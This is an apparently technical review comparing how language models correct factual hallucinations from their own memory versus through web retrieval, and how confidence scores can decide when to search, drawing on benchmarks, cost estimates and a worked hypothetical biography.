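A false claim can lead a model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now old. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections that are hard to answer in one step. Both models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime because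 it equalled 13 × 745, but in a separate conversation it recognised that 13 was not a factor.

When asked separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made in such justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These checks covered only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise the figures. Still, the results suggest that a model can correct many snowballed claims, provided it can't see its first answer while checking.

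Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more encouraging, because it found that models could recover from errors that researchers had planted in their mathematical reasoning, even without special training for reasoning. But a planted error in mathematics often conflicts with the steps around it, which may not be true of a factual error such as a wrong university in a biography.

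Self-correction can spread errors in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues tried a simple correction loop while testing TIGER, their more complex system for images, audio and video. In the loop, a model was given an image and its own caption, wrote feedback and revised the caption. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 7% to 8%, which is weak evidence of amplification because the rise is only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs. The captions also became less similar to the reference captions.

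A second test used 1,000 images of scenes such as beaches and kitchens, each without an object that often appears there. Feedback from the simple loop mentioned the missing object in 5% of cases, compared with 2% for TIGER. The measure counts any mention, so it may include feedback that correctly noted the object's absence.

Showing a model its draft while it writes feedback doesn't always amplify hallucinations. Volcano, an earlier method that also does this, left the share of captions that mention absent objects at 7% on the same model and reduced it from 6% to 4% on another.

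### A false claim on the reference list

ConFix encourages the model to rely on its confident claims. Suppose the Morvik biography has a sixth claim, "Morvik's first paper appeared in a Swedish journal." The claim is true, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.55, below the mean of 0.69 for all six claims. ConFix therefore selects it for revision and gives the model a reference list that includes the false claim about Copenhagen.

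Suppose also that a botanist in Morvik's position would have a 90% chance of publishing first in a Danish journal after studying in Copenhagen, and a 10% chance after studying elsewhere. If the model accepts the reference as true, it will replace "Swedish" with "Danish" and might score the new claim at 0.90. ConFix accepts the change because the score is higher, and the biography now has another false claim.

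The new error can then affect later revisions. If ConFix has also changed the flora's date to 1912 with a confidence of 0.70, the new mean is 0.82. In a second run, ConFix would add the false claim about the Danish journal to the reference list.

Using confident claims could still be a good policy on average. If the reference has probability $q$ of being true, the chance that the journal was Danish is

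$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.85$, the result is 0.78, so "Danish" is the better guess even though it is wrong for Morvik. But if only half of the claims that score 0.85 are true, the result is 0.50 and the reference doesn't help. The method therefore depends on how accurate the confident claims are.

### The dispute over correction from memory

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the main case against intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The table shows accuracy before and after two rounds of self-correction.

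| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% | 26% → 25% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 49% → 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% | – |

Some earlier studies reported gains from having models revise their answers, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59% under this procedure. Without access to the correct answers, the models could not judge their own reasoning well enough to avoid changing right answers to wrong ones.

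Huang and colleagues also suggest a more general reason for the decline. A well-trained model's first answer should already be the best it can give to the prompt, so asking it to review that answer adds no useful information and may push it towards a worse one. However, of these tests, only HotpotQA depends mainly on recalling facts, and GPT-4's decline there was six answers out of just 100.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replies that self-correction works with neutral prompts and at zero temperature, where the model always chooses the most probable token. These conditions are not sufficient, because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 performed worse after self-correction in the earlier tests at zero temperature with a neutral prompt, which said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

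Prompts seem to cause some of the harm. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, examined failures in models including o1 and GPT-4o. They found that asking a model to reconsider could make it waver even on simple factual questions, and that repeating the original question reduced the problem.

Yang and colleagues obtained better results by simply asking each question again. Accuracy rose in 24 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. Many of the gains were small, and one dataset had only yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer automatically makes it right. They express accuracy after correction as

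$$a' = a\,k + (1-a)\,f,$$

where $a$ is the original accuracy, $k$ is the share of right answers that stay right, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that become right. In their tests of Llama 3 8B, prompts that improved one share worsened the other. The last two columns apply the averages from those tests to models that start with 80% and 40% accuracy, assuming that the shares stay the same.

| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Starting at 80% | Starting at 40% |
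|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.6% | 53.9% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 79.9% | 47.2% |
| Ask for errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 56.3% |

Asking a model to find errors in its answers works best when most of them are wrong and does serious damage when most are right. This supports revising only low-confidence claims, but that leaves confident errors uncorrected.

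Defenders of correction from memory can reply that factual recall differs from reasoning. Asking a model to review a maths solution usually gives it the same problem again, but asking for one date is a different task from asking for a whole biography. A narrow question can recover knowledge that a broad prompt did not, as Chain-of-Verification showed when Llama 65B checked the names in its own lists.

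The scientist questions support this reply. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both narrower questions correctly. Lucky guesses inflate these figures, though. If models guess at random when they lack a fact, then for every error in which the model answered only one narrower question correctly, there could be another in which it also guessed the other answer correctly. The share of errors in which the model knew both facts could then be as low as zero for Claude at high effort, but would still be over half for Gemini.

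Identifying the error is also not enough if the model lacks the right answer. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) replaced terms in scientific answers from Reddit with false ones and marked them for the model. GPT-4o did best of the nine models tested, but restored the original term in only 28% of cases. The test required an exact match, so it probably missed some valid corrections.

The reply therefore applies to only some confident errors. A system that re-asks only about low-scoring claims would never ask where Morvik studied. Asking about every claim would avoid this, but it would take more queries, put more true claims at risk, and still fail where the model has learned the wrong answer.

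## How correction from memory compares with correction by retrieval

No one appears to have published a comparison of ConFix with retrieval, so the evidence has to come from related methods. The most useful study, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026), ran five correctors on the same answers with the same models, including one that relied only on the model's memory.

### The five correctors

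FactCorrector, the method they propose, looks for evidence on every claim:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and replaces pronouns with names.
2. The model writes a Google query for each claim. Software collects the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters from each page.
3. The model judges whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and attaches a probability to the verdict.
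4. Software combines the verdicts into a probability that each claim is true.
5. The model rewrites the answer. It corrects claims with a probability below 0.5, using the passages linked to them, and removes claims at exactly 0.5, which the search did not settle.
6. Software checks the new answer in the same way and keeps it only if factual precision has risen.

Step 4 uses a graphical model, a standard way of combining many uncertain pieces of evidence:

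$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an assignment of true or false to every claim and passage, each factor $f_j$ is larger when the assignment fits one piece of evidence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments in which it is true. Claims start at 0.5 and passages from reliable sources at 0.99. If several reliable sources date Morvik's flora to 1912, the probability of the claim that it dates from 1921 drops well below 0.5.

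The two established competing methods search less. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) searches once for the whole prompt, corrects each claim against the documents it finds, and rewrites the answer from the corrected claims. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises its own answer with the help of a search engine and then answers again.

The last two correctors are single prompts. The memory-only prompt (LLM1 in the study) tells the model to correct the answer from its internal knowledge. The document prompt (LLM2) supplies documents found for the question and tells the model not to use its own knowledge. It also lists claims that may be unverified and tells the model to remove any that the documents neither confirm nor refute, so the documents are not the only difference between the two prompts.

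The memory-only prompt is a weak example of correction from memory because it lacks confidence scores, a reference list and fresh questions. In the self-endorsement experiments, rewriting from endorsed claims did far better than a plain instruction to refine.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report improvement as a relative gain. If $S_r$ is the score of the original response and $S_c$ the score of the correction,

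$$G(S) = \frac{2\,(S_c - S_r)}{S_c + S_r}.$$

A rise in precision from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a gain of 0.29, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives −0.29. The published figures are averages of these gains over answers. An answer with no supported claims gets the maximum gain of 2 if its correction contains even one, so wholly false answers have a large effect on the average.

### VELI5: explanations with planted errors

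VELI5, a benchmark from the same study, uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are popular replies from the forum, and the other half are false answers that Mixtral 8x22B wrote on request. One of the false answers is that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name.

On 200 of these answers, the memory-only prompt raised average precision across four models by 0.17, from 0.71 to 0.88. The document prompt also raised it by 0.17, RAC by 0.16, and FactCorrector by 0.21. FactCorrector's lead over the memory-only prompt was statistically significant for only one of the four models.

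Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training. It probably also helped that the errors were planted. A model usually hallucinates because it lacks a fact or fails to recall it, but Mixtral wrote the false Nakamoto answer on request, and any of the four models would have the correct information.

Annotators also checked FactCorrector's corrections to 30 VELI5 answers. It corrected 67% of the false claims, but it kept only 61% of the true claims intact and lost 28% entirely. Precision does not measure these losses, which show that a system can lose true claims during rewriting even when it uses retrieval.

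### Biographies

ChatGPT wrote the 183 biographies in the second test. These are the relative gains in precision:

| Corrector | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-only prompt | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Document prompt | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| CRITIC | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| RAC | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| FactCorrector | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

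Averaged over the four models, precision fell from 0.64 to 0.63 with the memory-only prompt and rose to 0.84 with the document prompt. FactCorrector significantly beat the memory-only prompt with every model, but it did not significantly beat RAC or the document prompt with any of them. Having documents mattered much more than how they were used, except for CRITIC, whose instructions the models often failed to follow.

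How well memory works seems to depend more on the kind of fact than on training overlap. Someone who understands light can answer one VELI5 question by working out that a rainbow would still form if sunlight were polarised, but they would have to remember or look up the year a botanist's book was published. Training overlap cannot explain why memory did well on VELI5 and badly here, because the models had almost certainly seen Wikipedia too.

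Longer biographies also contributed to the result for gpt-oss-120b. When the model corrected from memory, its biographies grew from 16 claims to 36 on average and precision fell from 0.56 to 0.33, which implies that unsupported claims rose from about 7 per biography to about 24. With the document prompt, its biographies also grew to 36 claims, but precision rose to 0.79 because the documents supplied enough true material for the added length, which the model's memory had not.

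### Answers that need little correction

In the third test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 200 questions from the AskHistorians forum. Most answers were already good, with an average precision of 0.83, and most correctors had no effect or made them worse. The memory-only prompt had relative gains of 0.00, −0.02, −0.08 and −0.49. The worst result was again from gpt-oss-120b, which expanded the answers from 18 claims to 42. Relative gains ranged from −0.07 to 0.01 for the document prompt, from −0.06 to 0.12 for RAC, and from 0.00 to 0.04 for FactCorrector.

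Llama's precision was 0.89 both before and after it corrected its own text from memory alone. This is the only case in the three tests where a model corrected its own text, apart from the false answers that Mixtral wrote on request for VELI5. In every case except Llama's, the correcting model could draw on knowledge that the writer lacked or had ignored.

A fourth test, CONFLICTS, used 100 true claims from Wikidata that needed no correction. Across five models, the memory-only prompt kept the original meaning in 17–40% of cases, compared with 73–89% for RAC and 60–97% for FactCorrector.

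This result is weak evidence against correction from memory because the prompt told the model not to copy the original answer, even though copying is the right response to a true claim. The document prompt, which contained the same instruction, kept the meaning in only 6–29% of cases. The judge, another language model, also counted a claim as changed if the correction added important information, so many of the changed claims may still have been true. The test mainly shows that a corrector must be allowed to leave a claim unchanged, which ConFix does with its "NoError" option.

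Retrieval also carries its own risk, because a false passage can lead the system to change a true claim. In CONFLICTS, each true claim came with one passage that supported it and one false passage that contradicted it, and RAC changed the meaning of 11–27% of these claims.

### A checker that favours search

All the precision scores come from FactReasoner, the checker built into FactCorrector, and the model that corrected the answers also ran the checker. The same VELI5 answers had a precision of 0.78 when Llama 3.3 checked them and 0.62 when gpt-oss-120b did, so differences between models are hard to interpret. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if this checker's score rises, which gives it an advantage over the other methods and probably explains much of its good performance on AskHistorians.

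The checker also disadvantages correction from memory. It counts a claim as supported only if a Google search finds a passage supporting it, so a true claim that the top results do not mention lowers precision. When gpt-oss-120b corrected biographies from memory, there was a relative gain of −0.24 in verifiability, which measures how many claims the search results could either support or contradict. Some of the unsupported claims may therefore have been true. But the memory-only prompt did well on VELI5 under the same checker, so this bias is probably too small to explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.84.

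Similar overlap affects other studies. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) observes that search-based correction usually relies on Wikipedia or Google and is often tested on biographies. FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia, so a system that retrieves the person's Wikipedia page can correct its output using the text it will be scored against.

### The same method with and without search

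Gou and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though with models from early 2023. In CRITIC, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and tries again, for up to three rounds. The full version can search Google and read an extract of up to 400 characters from the top page. Another version uses the same prompt but has the model write the evidence itself. These are ChatGPT's F1 scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets, including AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions that adds several reference answers to deal with ambiguity.

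| Version | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, after reasoning | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Self-criticism without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| Searching while answering | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| Self-criticism with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

On average, self-criticism added 2.3 points without search and 7.7 points with it. For the older model text-davinci-003, it added nothing without search and 5.6 points with it. A majority vote, which also uses only the model's memory, did as well as self-criticism without search. On TriviaQA, it almost matched self-criticism with search, because the questions concern fairly well-known facts and search had less to add.

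On TriviaQA, searching while answering scored nearly ten points lower than answering from memory, so search does not guarantee a better answer. The best method started with the model's answer from memory and used search to check it. Even that method changed some right answers to wrong ones. Limiting revisions to answers that were actually wrong raised ChatGPT's average by another 4.6 points. A good confidence signal could achieve part of that gain, with or without search.

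*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a model finds errors from memory and with web search. GPT-3.5 wrote articles on 150 topics, and the researchers checked the first five sentences of each. The model turned each important detail into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a baseball player was born in 1953, then answered it either from memory or after a web search.

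From memory, the model found 46% of the false details and wrongly flagged 25% of the true ones. With search, it found 88% and wrongly flagged 32%. Overall accuracy was 65% from memory and 75% with search. Judging from the published figures, about a third of the details were false, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than the model was from memory. The yes-or-no format may have underestimated how well the model can do from memory, since models tend to agree with claims in such questions.

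That study's best-known result is a fall in false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. The method used search both to check details and to repair them. The study did not test repair from memory, so the result provides no evidence for self-correction. With search, the model repaired 58% of the false sentences it had correctly flagged and introduced errors into 3% of the true sentences it had flagged by mistake.

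Some repairs were odd. In an article about a man called Harry S. Kennedy, the model had written that he was the 35th president of the United States. The repair changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but irrelevant to the article. Huang lists the same weakness for RARR, an earlier method that revises text using search. Its edits can be supported by good evidence and still change the intent of the original text.

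### Comparisons of whole systems

One result seems to favour correction from memory, but it does not isolate the effect of search. On FActScore's biographies, Llama 65B scored 71.4 with Chain-of-Verification, which prompts a model with questions about its own draft. PerplexityAI, a commercial system that searches the web, scored 61.6. The two systems used different underlying models, and Dhuliawala and colleagues took the PerplexityAI figure from earlier work.

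Chain-of-Verification's biographies contained 12.3 claims on average, about 9 supported and 3.5 unsupported. PerplexityAI's contained 40.8, about 25 supported and 16 unsupported. A reader who wants few errors would prefer Chain-of-Verification, but one who wants to learn about the person might prefer PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI also did better on very rare facts, where re-asking the model is least likely to help because it may never have stored the answer.

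Other results on biographies favor retrieval. Li and Flanigan report that GPT-3.5 scored 78.9 on the same measure when writing from memory. Correcting those biographies with search raised the score to 79.6 with RARR and 85.2 with CRITIC. GPT-3.5 scored 93.4 when given the search results before writing. Applying RARR and CRITIC to the biographies written with search results lowered the score to 85.5 and 92.0, respectively.

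Retrieval helped most when it came before the writing, and correcting text that was already accurate did harm. RAC therefore treats drafts written from memory differently from drafts written with documents. It sends every claim in a draft from memory for correction. For a draft that used documents, it first labels each claim as true, false or not mentioned in them, and corrects only the false ones. It keeps the claims that the documents do not mention, because removing them gave worse results in preliminary tests.

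Li and Flanigan also collected scores for specially trained versions of Llama 2 7B. The best version without retrieval, which was trained to judge whether its own answers were true, scored 46.5, while a version trained to retrieve documents selectively scored 81.2. The scores come from different studies, but few differences in set-up would produce a gap of 35 points.

### The results side by side

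The first three rows of this table give precision averaged over the four models in the FactCorrector study. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the document prompt and the second for FactCorrector.

| Test | Before correction | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5, precision | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.92 |
| ChatGPT's biographies, precision | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.84, 0.86 |
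| AskHistorians, precision | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| CRITIC with ChatGPT, average F1 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| False details found in GPT-3.5's articles | – | 46% | 88% |
| FActScore biographies, Llama 65B and PerplexityAI | 55.9 (Llama) | 71.4 | 61.6 (PerplexityAI) |

Correction by retrieval is clearly better than correction from memory when the answer depends on specific facts about individual people, but it has little or no advantage when general knowledge is enough to expose the error, as on VELI5.

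None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. The gap may be smaller for those models on well-known subjects, since even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts in the recall experiments. But better recall does not supply obscure details a model never learned or events after its training.

Search can also fail on recent events. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name is faithful to its source but gives the wrong current officeholder. Several pages can also repeat a single mistaken article, and their agreement is then no better evidence than agreement among five samples from one model.

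### What each approach costs

Correction from memory requires no searches but often needs more model calls. The number of searches varies widely between retrieval methods. By Li and Flanigan's count, RAC makes one search per answer and CRITIC makes three, while RARR makes one for each question it generates about each sentence. With three questions per sentence, RARR would make 24 searches for an eight-sentence answer.

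This table estimates the work needed to correct a draft of 16 claims, about the length of a biography written by ChatGPT. It assumes that ConFix finds six doubtful claims and makes one attempt at each, that Chain-of-Verification generates one question per claim, and that RAC corrects each claim in a separate call.

| Method | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-only prompt | 0 | 1 |
| ConFix with P(True) | 0 | about 35 |
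| Chain-of-Verification, factor+revise | 0 | about 34 |
| Self-endorsement with ten drafts | 0 | about 1,440 comparisons, plus nine further drafts |
| RAC | 1 | about 18 |
| FactCorrector, checking the draft once | 16 | up to 768 comparisons |

RAC needs about half as many calls as ConFix or Chain-of-Verification, although its prompts are longer because they contain documents. On biographies, RAC also did about as well as FactCorrector, which has to repeat its comparisons whenever it checks a revision. Efficiency is therefore a weak argument for correction from memory if a single search is enough. The case for correction from memory is stronger when a system works offline or when text is too private to send to a search engine.

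Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by training a model with 5 billion parameters on corrections that FactCorrector had produced. This model makes each correction in one call. Its relative gains in precision were 0.08 to 0.25 on VELI5, which resembles its training data, but only −0.04 to 0.05 on biographies.

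## Using confidence to decide when to search

A system can combine memory and search by keeping the claims the model is confident about and searching only for the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, it would search for two of the five claims in the Morvik biography. Those searches could confirm that the flora exists and correct its date to 1912, but the false claim about Copenhagen, which has a confidence of 0.85, would stay in the biography. A threshold of 0.9 would catch that error too, but would require a third search.

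### What a threshold saves and lets through

Suppose a system handles 1,000 claims, each search costs one cent, and the system skips the search when confidence in a claim is above a threshold. If a share $s$ of the claims is above the threshold and a share $e$ of those is false, the system saves $1{,}000\,s$ cents and lets through $1{,}000\,s\,e$ false claims. The shares in this table are invented.

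| Threshold | Claims not searched | False among them | Saved | False claims let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 3% | $4 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 5% | $6 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 10% | $8 | 80 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 saves another $2 but lets through 18 more false claims, a saving of about 11 cents per extra error. The change is worthwhile only if a false claim costs the user less than 11 cents. The average saving across all 600 claims is 20 cents per error, which makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because the extra claims are less reliable than the first 400.

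This assumes that a search always gives the right answer. If searching corrects 80% of false claims but makes 2% of true ones false, searching for those 200 extra claims would remove a net total of about 11 errors instead of 18, and each error removed would cost about 19 cents.

Searching for only some well-chosen questions can give much of the benefit of searching for all of them. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), searching for 25% of trivia questions raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 9.1 points, compared with 17.8 points when searching for every question.

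Scoring also takes time. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, timed Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. Answering from memory, which also produced the confidence score, took 107 milliseconds, while fetching one passage and answering from it took 132. A system that scores every question first must therefore skip the search for 81% of them before it saves any time. With five passages per search, it must skip 53%.

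### When selective search is more accurate

Selective search can also improve accuracy, because a retrieved passage sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions on which search turns a wrong answer into a right one, and $\rho^-$ the share on which it does the reverse. Dong and colleagues prove that a perfect choice for every question beats the better of "always search" and "never search" by exactly

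$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

The potential gain therefore depends on the search engine as well as the model. When Qwen3-8B received five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer, search corrected 33.7% of answers and made 3.7% wrong, so deciding perfectly when to search could add only 3.7 points over always searching. With passages from a 3.5-million-passage Wikipedia index, search corrected 14.7% and made 13.2% wrong. In that setting, using the model's token probabilities to decide when to search gained 5.1 points over the best policy that ignored confidence, with both limited to an average of two passages per question.

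Confidence was useful for deciding whether to search, but not for deciding how many passages to read. AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.74 for predicting whether a first passage would help or harm. They were 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance, for choosing between one passage and five.

### ConfRAG: searching when the model says it is unsure

Some earlier systems used the confidence of individual tokens to decide when to search. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) describes FLARE as searching again whenever the model's tentative next sentence contains low-confidence tokens. This can catch a year the model is unsure of before it affects the rest of the answer. But uncertainty about wording can also trigger a search, and a long answer may need several searches in a row.

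Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, a study from Meta, instead judge the whole short answer. They had found that stated confidence was too unreliable to use without training: when Llama 3.1 70B gave 80% on one benchmark, it was right only 33% of the time. So they trained it to admit doubt:

1. The model answered 3,000 simple questions built from DBpedia, a public database, about subjects ranging from famous to obscure.
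2. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, compared the answers with the correct ones.
3. Training taught the model to give the correct answer where it had been right and to reply "I am unsure about the answer" where it had been wrong.

The researchers also prompted the model to answer only if it was confident, both in training and in use. When they used the correct answer as the label for every question in step 3, including those the model had got wrong, its error rate on DBpedia rose from 26% to 49%. This training had taught the model to state facts whether or not it had already learned them.

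ConfRAG always uses search for questions about facts that change. For other questions, it uses the search results only if the trained model replies that it is unsure. The software starts the model and the search together, then stops the search if the model answers. This keeps delays short, but the search request may already have gone out, so the method may save more time than money.

The next table shows the percentage of questions the model answered right and wrong without search. CRAG includes both simple questions and ones that need reasoning, and the test used only questions whose answers do not change over time. The last column is calculated from the others.

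| Benchmark | Before training (right / wrong) | After training (right / wrong) | Errors among answers given after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 / 26.0 | 31.5 / 5.2 | 14% |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 / 21.0 | 32.5 / 4.2 | 11% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 35.9 | 4.9 / 2.1 | 30% |
| CRAG | 58.7 / 25.7 | 39.4 / 4.4 | 10% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that wrong answers fell to about 5% of all questions or fewer, but the error rate is two to fourteen times as high among the questions the model answers without a search. At one cent per search, skipping those searches would save up to $4.38 on 1,000 CRAG questions and let through 44 errors. On SimpleQA, it would save 70 cents and let through 21 errors. The training also made the model withhold many right answers, so the system searches for facts the model could have supplied.

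With a real search system, accuracy and median delay were as follows.

| Policy | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 20.0%, 0.48 s | 58.7%, 0.48 s |
| Always search | 78.1%, 1.90 s | 61.1%, 1.90 s |
| ConfRAG | 77.2%, 1.80 s | 62.3%, 1.28 s |

ConfRAG was about as accurate as always searching and cut the delay by a third on CRAG. But CRAG is a weak test of routing, because even always searching added only 2.4 points. On SimpleQA, where search helped a lot, the model had low confidence on 93% of the questions, so ConfRAG saved little time. The study compares ConfRAG with other ways of training a model to decline, but not with FLARE, so it does not show that judging confidence over whole answers works better than judging it token by token.

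### PCC: two scores and four routes

PCC, short for Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency, checks one claim at a time and uses two scores to decide both whether to search and how. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, define certainty from the probabilities of the model's verdict. If $p_T$ is the total probability of tokens that mean "true" and $p_F$ the total for "false", then

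$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two most probable tokens give the same verdict,}\\ |p_T - p_F| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line can overstate certainty. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21. Ignoring capitalization, the model is nearly undecided, with 0.55 for true and 0.45 for false, but $\tau$ is 1.

For the consistency score, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. A small classifier estimates how strongly they contradict each other, $\bar\phi$, and

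$$\gamma = 1 - \bar\phi.$$

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital should name Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations will agree. If the model doesn't know, it may go along with each assumption and contradict itself.

PCC has a cut-off for each score, which gives four routes:

| Certainty | Consistency | What PCC does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives the verdict from memory |
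| High | Low | Searches for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most |
| Low | High | Has the model suggest a search for the missing information |
| Low | Low | Has an agent search repeatedly until it has enough evidence |

The tests used 187 scientific claims from SciFact, claims from FELM-WK that language models wrote, and 190 claims from HoVER that each require combining four pieces of evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 on true and false claims. The second column shows the best score in each case among three checkers that always search. FIRE searches when the model's verbalised confidence is low.

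| Benchmark | Always search (true / false) | FIRE (true / false) | PCC (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| FELM-WK | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.68 |
| HoVER | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.76 |

PCC beat the always-searching checkers by 3 to 8 points. With GPT-4o mini, it ranged from 2 points worse to 8 points better. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because two of the datasets have fewer than 200 claims.

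PCC also searches differently from FIRE, so its gain may not come from skipping searches. PCC still did better when Wang and colleagues gave it the same search tool as FIRE, which suggests that its scores are better than verbalised confidence for deciding when to search. But they did not test PCC's own search methods on every claim, and they did not report how many searches it avoided.

It is also unclear whether PCC needs both scores. Their harmonic mean had a lower calibration error than verbalised confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone had a lower error than the mean in nine of them.

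### Routing with newer models

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested a simpler rule on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence, and the system searched if that confidence was below a threshold. The results are averages over 3,000 questions per model.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
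|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search for the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | – |
| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The rule used 20% fewer passages than always searching but 28% more tokens, because most questions needed both a provisional answer and a final one. It also did better than choosing at random which questions to search for.

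The improvement over always searching is harder to attribute to routing. The best threshold for GPT-5.5 was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model's stated confidence was 1.0. It searched for at least 96% of questions in every dataset, but GPT-5.5 still gained 0.016 on average, the same as the average across all three models. On one dataset, it searched for every question under both policies but scored 0.015 higher with the confidence rule. Differences in prompts or random variation must explain at least part of the gain.

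### Self-verification with documents

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CoVe-RAG+, which combines Chain-of-Verification with retrieval for engineering work. The system drafts an answer from retrieved documents, writes a check question for each claim, and answers each question from the same documents. If confidence in one of these answers is low, the system fetches more documents and tries again. It flags claims it still can't verify.

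The study reports FActScores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already published the same three scores, and the same 28% improvement, for Llama 65B's biographies. Their scores were for the draft, the joint version and factor+revise, none of which involved retrieval. Separate experiments on engineering data would be very unlikely to match all three scores to the decimal, so this comparison is not usable evidence that the combination works.

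Five engineers also rated 100 answers for factual accuracy, giving CoVe-RAG+ 4.6 out of 5 and Chain-of-Verification 3.8. They did not rate retrieval alone, so their scores do not measure what self-verification adds to retrieval.

### Errors that routing leaves in place

A confident error never triggers a search. If a model is confident in the false claim that Morvik studied in Copenhagen and repeats it under both of PCC's assumptions, PCC will confirm the claim from memory. In the OSCAR tests, 15–20% of wrong answers to factual questions showed no disagreement.

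Confidence can also fail on the questions where search would help most. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The AUROC is for the model's confidence when it answers without search.

| Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
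| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
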